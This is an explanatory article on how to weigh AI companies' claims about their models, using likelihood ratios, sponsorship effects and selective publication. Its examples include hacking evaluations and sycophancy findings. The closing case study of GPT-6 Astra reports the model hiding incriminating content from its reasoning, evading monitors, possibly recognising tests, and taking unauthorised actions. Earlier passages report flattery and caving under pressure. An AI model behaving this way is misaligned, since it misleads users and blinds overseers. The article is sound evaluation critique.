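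Evidence on finding weaknesses was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so people were also searching much harder. An earlier model with the same budget might have found many of the same weaknesses. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding weaknesses, but that the size of its improvement was unclear.

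The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and in April its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field already improving rapidly. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and was the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-protected company.

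In May the institute published results for a newer version, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, presented this as new ability gained within a month of launch. But Epoch AI explains that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal one and a stronger one that Glasswing partners had received on 7 April, and attributes the 3 out of 10 to the stronger version. The institute had apparently tested the early version first, so much of the reported advance came from switching to the version that partners already had.

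The same confusion affected the sceptics. Some had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview, which was about right for the early version. Others compared the released version with GPT-5.5 on benchmarks where both scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

Even with the versions told apart, ten attempts is a very small sample. If the two versions were equally good at the first attack and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still finish at least three ahead by chance about one time in five. The second attack and Epoch AI's wider set of benchmarks are better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

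### Whether the four comparisons show a sponsorship effect

In three of the four comparisons, a company overstated its evidence in its own favour. Legal vendors promised almost no hallucinations but used narrow definitions. In its risk report, Anthropic presented a missing answer as a reassuring one, and in its account of Mythos Preview it claimed a leap in two abilities when outsiders could clearly confirm only one. In the fourth comparison, the exchange between the labs, Anthropic instead ranked a competitor's model above its own.

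These results are too mixed to show a consistent sponsorship effect, and the companies' main conclusions were often confirmed. METR agreed about the risk from Opus 4.6, and the government institute confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. The legal tools also hallucinated less than GPT-4, as their makers had claimed. The companies were more often wrong about how much they had shown than about the direction of the result.

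Four prominent cases can't show how common this is, because outsiders tend to check claims that are famous or look doubtful. The cases also lack the matched measurements that made Oostrom's same-drug comparisons possible. Thomson Reuters' 90% and the Stanford team's 42% come closest, but they were measured on different questions. To measure a sponsorship effect in AI, researchers would need many models that both the maker and an outsider had tested on the same benchmark, in the same version and with the same settings. They could then use Oostrom's subtraction to see whether models usually lead their rivals by more in their makers' tests than in outsiders' tests.

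## Deciding how much a claim should change your mind

The checks so far can reveal weaknesses in a claim, but a reader still has to decide how much to believe it. A likelihood ratio helps by comparing how probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 4 is four times as likely if the claim is true. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind.

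### A single test

Suppose a company reports that its new chatbot flatters users less than its old one. It preregistered one test, so readers know there were no others to choose from. The calculation has four steps:

1. Decide how likely the claim was before the result. At even odds, 1 to 1, the probability is 50%.
2. Estimate how often the test would favour the new chatbot if the claim is true (here 80%) and if it is false (20%).
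3. Divide the two. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4.
4. Multiply the odds by the ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, which is a probability of 4 in 5, or 80%.

The starting odds should come from other evidence where there is any. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies and found that all of them flattered and agreed with users, with no significant trend over time. It is therefore reasonable to start at even odds that a new model flatters less than an old one. But *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian news report, describes Stanford research in which Owen Queen and a colleague reran the tests behind 50 well-known findings using 20 newer models. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, but flattery had increased. A reader who gives this research more weight might start at odds of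 1 to 2, and the same test would then raise the probability from 33% to 67%.

The 20% is often the hardest number to estimate, because you have to imagine how a test could favour the claim even if the claim is false. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users so much. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company later admitted that its tests of the model's behaviour before release "generally looked good". Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. If a test would favour the new chatbot 70% of the time even when the claim is false, the ratio is 80 ÷ 70, or 1.14, and the probability rises from 50% to only 53%.

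A test can also be too short. *SPINE* (2026) measured how often models gave up a correct position when a user kept pressing them, and every model did so more often as the conversation went on. A company that scored only first replies could truthfully report less flattery and miss this later decline.

### Several tests, one published

Now suppose the company could run five independent tests of the same quality and publish any favourable one.

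1. If the claim is true, each test has a 20% chance of coming out badly. All five do so with a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so the company has something to publish 99.97% of the time.
2. If the claim is false, each test has an 80% chance of coming out badly. All five do so with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, so the company has something to publish 67.2% of the time.
3. The ratio is 99.97 ÷ 67.2, or about 1.49.
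4. The odds become 1.49 to 1, and the probability is 1.49 ÷ 2.49, or about 60%.

The published test may be as good as the preregistered one, but it is weaker evidence because the company could probably have produced a favourable result even if the claim were false. If readers could see all five results, each favourable one would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 4, and each unfavourable one would divide them by 4.

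| What readers see | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One preregistered test, favourable | 4 | 80% |
| One favourable test, chosen from up to five | 1.49 | 60% |
| All five tests, one favourable | 1/64 | 2% |
| All five tests, three favourable | 4 | 80% |
| All five tests, all favourable | 1,024 | 99.9% |

The 60% is therefore an average over very different situations, and a reader would need the missing results to know which one applies. A reader who thinks the company was equally likely to have run one test or five gets a ratio of about 2.06 and a probability of 67%. If the five tests share most of their questions, the company has fewer independent chances to get a good result by luck, and the ratio stays closer to 4.

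### An outside replication

If an outsider runs one more test of the same quality, and would publish the result either way, that result multiplies or divides the odds by another 4.

| | Before the outside test | Outside test favourable | Outside test unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company preregistered one test | 80% | 94% | 50% |
| Company chose from five tests | 60% | 86% | 27% |

This assumes the outside test would not fail in the same way as the company's. Suppose three-quarters of the company's misleadingly good results would come from a fault in its questions. An outsider who reused those questions would then get a favourable result at least 75% of the time even if the claim were false. The ratio for the second test would be at most 80 ÷ 75, or 1.07, and the probability would rise only from 80% to 81%. An outsider can reuse a company's questions to check whether it reported its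 result correctly, but needs new ones to check whether the chatbot really flatters less.

One real claim of this kind has partial outside support. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that flattery was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" answers. *SPINE* later found that Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave in least often among the commercial models it tested. This result fits Anthropic's claim, but ranking well among rivals isn't the same as improving on an older model, so the result deserves a ratio well below 4.

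### Subtracting a sponsorship effect

The likelihood ratio helps a reader judge whether a claim is true. If a company reports the size of an improvement, the reader could instead subtract the amount that sponsorship usually adds.

The best-known estimate of how much sponsorship adds to a drug's apparent lead is 0.17 standard deviations, from Oostrom's comparison of the same drugs under different funders. A drug that leads by 0.35 without sponsorship would appear to lead by 0.52 with it, so sponsorship would account for about a third of the apparent lead. This fraction is rough because 0.35 is the average for all the treatments in the sample, sponsored or not. Oostrom estimates that removing the sponsorship effect would cut a sponsored drug's lead over the others in its trial by about half.

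Nothing in AI research justifies discounting a company's reported improvement by a third or by half. If the chatbot company reports that flattery fell from 30% of answers to 18%, taking a third off that 12-percentage-point drop would leave 8 points, and taking off half would leave 6.

The effect varies even among psychiatric drugs. Oostrom found it was larger for drugs with bigger markets and for those among the first of their kind. The drug trials also measured a lead over a placebo or a competing drug, while the chatbot company is comparing two of its own products. And an AI company may gain from an alarming result, in which case subtracting would adjust the estimate in the wrong direction.

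A reader can also correct for the same bias twice. Unpublished trials probably explain most of Oostrom's effect, and the ratio of 1.49 already allows for unpublished tests. Someone who uses that ratio and then takes a third off the improvement has corrected for unpublished results twice. The same can happen in medicine, because there is some evidence that doctors already discount company-funded trials, and a further correction could repeat that discount.

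To estimate the sponsorship effect in AI research, researchers would have to compare results from companies and outsiders on the same tests. If a company found a drop of 12 points and an outsider found a drop of 7, the sponsorship effect for that launch would be 5 points. Researchers would need to average over many launches, including those for which the company published nothing, because selective publication was the main source of bias in the drug trials.

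Outsiders can now produce their half of this data cheaply. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) ran fixed, public tests on four years of releases from many developers, for a few dollars per model or less. To produce the other half, companies would have to run the same tests before launch and publish every result.

### Dismissing a sound result because of its source

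Some readers make the opposite mistake and ignore any finding from a company with something to sell, which amounts to setting the ratio to 1. That is right only if the company would have published the same result whether or not it was true.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company would have reported less flattery whatever its preregistered test found. If the claim is true, a favourable report then appears 82% of the time (90% of 80%, plus 10%). If it is false, one appears 28% of the time (90% of 20%, plus 10%). The ratio falls from 4 to 2.9, and the probability that the claim is true falls from 80% to 75%. Even if the chance is 50%, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability is 60%, so a well-designed company test is still some evidence for a very suspicious reader.

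Ignoring companies would also mean discarding findings that embarrass them. Anthropic, as quoted by Willison (2026), reported that Claude flattered people in 9% of conversations where they asked for personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misbehaviour and less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. xAI's own report on Grok 4.1 pointed to rising flattery, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*.

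### How true results can mislead

A reader who accepts every sound result can still be misled if someone else chooses which results to show. The tobacco industry relied on this. In 1954 its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest. Some of the research the committee supported was excellent, including Wilhelm Hueper's work, which showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The committee backed him because another cause of the disease drew attention away from cigarettes.

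Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model to find out whether such selection could mislead people by itself. It has three kinds of participant:

1. Scientists compare action A, which works 50% of the time, with action B, which works slightly more often. They share their results and update their beliefs.
2. Policymakers do no research. They start out sceptical of B and update on the results they receive from some of the scientists.
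3. A propagandist sees all the results and passes on to the policymakers only those that make B look worse than A.

Every result is real, and the propagandist has no influence on the scientists. Yet in many runs the scientists correctly settled on B while the policymakers became nearly certain that A was better.

Small studies are much more likely to mislead. If A works half the time and B works 55% of the time, a study with ten trials will make B look worse than A about 26% of the time. With 100 trials this happens about 13% of the time, and with 1,000 trials less than 0.1% of the time. Twenty scientists running ten trials each would give the propagandist about five misleading results per round. Adding scientists didn't reliably help policymakers who still listened to the same number of them, because it also gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

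In another version, the propagandist runs its own honest experiments and publishes only the ones that favour A. Its best strategy is to make each experiment as small as possible. With 1,000 trials of B, it could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 450 or so failures, which would make it look as if B never works. Behavioural findings about AI often come from studies this small, since a single conversation in which a chatbot flatters someone is a study with one trial. A critic could collect 450 such conversations, or a company 550 good ones, without inventing any.

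Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a journalist who always reports one result on each side. This never made the policymakers' beliefs more accurate than reporting two random results would have, and it often slowed them down.

The policymakers in the model treat each result as if nobody had selected it, like a reader who uses a ratio of 4 for a test that a company picked from five. Real readers can avoid this mistake, but Weatherall and colleagues warn that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave people permanently divided. If enthusiasts ignore universities and critics ignore companies, for example, new evidence may never bring them together. It is safer to ask how each result was selected, whoever produced it, and to get results directly from many researchers. A reader should also notice when several articles repeat the same few studies, since each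 repetition can feel like new evidence.

### The checklist

A reader should still work out the producer's interests first, because they show where to look for problems. The table instead ranks the checks by how much each can change the answer in the flattery example, where the company's single test gave a probability of 80%.

| Check | What to find out | Effect on the 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing results | How many tests, versions and measures did the producer try, and did it release them all? | 60% if it chose from five tests, 2% if the other four came out badly |
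| 2. Outside results | Has someone with different interests tested the same version for the same behaviour? | 94% if they agree, 50% if they don't |
| 3. Original wording | Does the first source make the claim that others repeat? | 50% if it measured something unrelated |
| 4. Scenario, comparison and scoring | Could the test have come out well even if the claim were false? | 53% if it would do so 70% of the time |
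| 5. Producer's interests | Which result would the producer have wanted? | 75% if there is a 10% chance it would have reported that result anyway |
| 6. Outside evaluator's ties | Who chose and paid the evaluator, and who could block its report? | 91% instead of 94% if the lab hired two evaluators and could block bad reports |

These effects depend on the numbers chosen for the example, and their order could change for another claim. For instance, an evaluator's ties matter more if its report is the only evidence.

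### The checklist applied to GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it was "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports this partly with a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its programming agent. In the simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The claim to judge is that Astra misbehaves less often than Sol on this kind of work.

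**Missing results.** The difference is unlikely to be due to luck. Even if the simulation had produced only 40 flags for Sol and 20 for Astra, chance would create a gap that large between two equally well-behaved models only about one time in 70. Selection is harder to rule out, because the simulation is one of many tests in the card and OpenAI chose which to put in the summary. According to the card's change log, the company later updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. It also removed a chart from a related section, saying the chart caused confusion. So the company does correct its reports, but readers on launch day had a less complete account.

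Outsiders can't easily repeat a simulation built from OpenAI's internal tasks. OpenAI worked with an outside firm, Gray Swan, to test whether malicious instructions could take over the model, but that is a different behaviour. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* included Astra, but it measured flattery.

**Original wording.** The system card, which is the original source, reports half as many flags. That doesn't establish that there was half as much misbehaviour, and "better aligned" is a broader claim than either.

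**Scenario, comparison and scoring.** The most serious problem is that the monitor may have caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. The same card reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests Astra also evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, Astra could have received fewer of them without behaving better. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases, while Astra got 40 flags. If the monitor also caught 80% of Astra's cases, Astra misbehaved 50 times, half as often as Sol. If it caught 60%, Astra misbehaved about 67 times, and if it caught 40%, Astra misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol.

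Such a large drop in detection seems unlikely, because OpenAI found the evasion mostly when it had told the model to evade monitoring. The company also reports that Astra took fewer destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in simulated browsing and office work. But OpenAI lists as a limitation that Astra may have recognised some of the simulations as tests. On 9 September the company added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

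**Producer's interests.** OpenAI was launching its most capable model so far, and the first to reach its "Critical" level for hacking ability. It had a strong reason to reassure customers and governments, and the result is what you would expect from a company with that incentive. But OpenAI also included an unwelcome finding in the summary, that Astra is harder to monitor, which makes it less likely that the company was hiding bad results in general.

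**Outside evaluator's ties.** No outside evaluator produced this figure, so there are no ties to examine and no independent support to add.

The last step is to turn these answers into numbers, which requires judgement. Even odds are a cautious starting point. If Astra really does misbehave less, the simulation would probably show this about 80% of the time. If it doesn't, a sound test would still show that it does about 20% of the time, but the monitoring problem, the possibility that Astra recognised the tests and OpenAI's choice of what to highlight raise this to perhaps 40%. The result is then twice as likely if Astra misbehaves less than if it doesn't, which raises the probability that it does from 50% to 67%. Using 30% instead of 40% would give 73%, and using 60% would give 57%.

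Astra therefore probably misbehaves less often than Sol on programming tasks like OpenAI's own, at odds of about two to one, or 67%. There is less reason to believe that it misbehaves only half as often, and little reason to extend the result to other kinds of work or to later versions of Astra. A favourable outside test with a ratio of 4 would raise the 67% to 89%, while an unfavourable one would lower it to 33%. OpenAI could itself provide useful evidence by having people review a random sample of both models' actions, including those the monitor did not flag, without seeing the model's name or reasoning.
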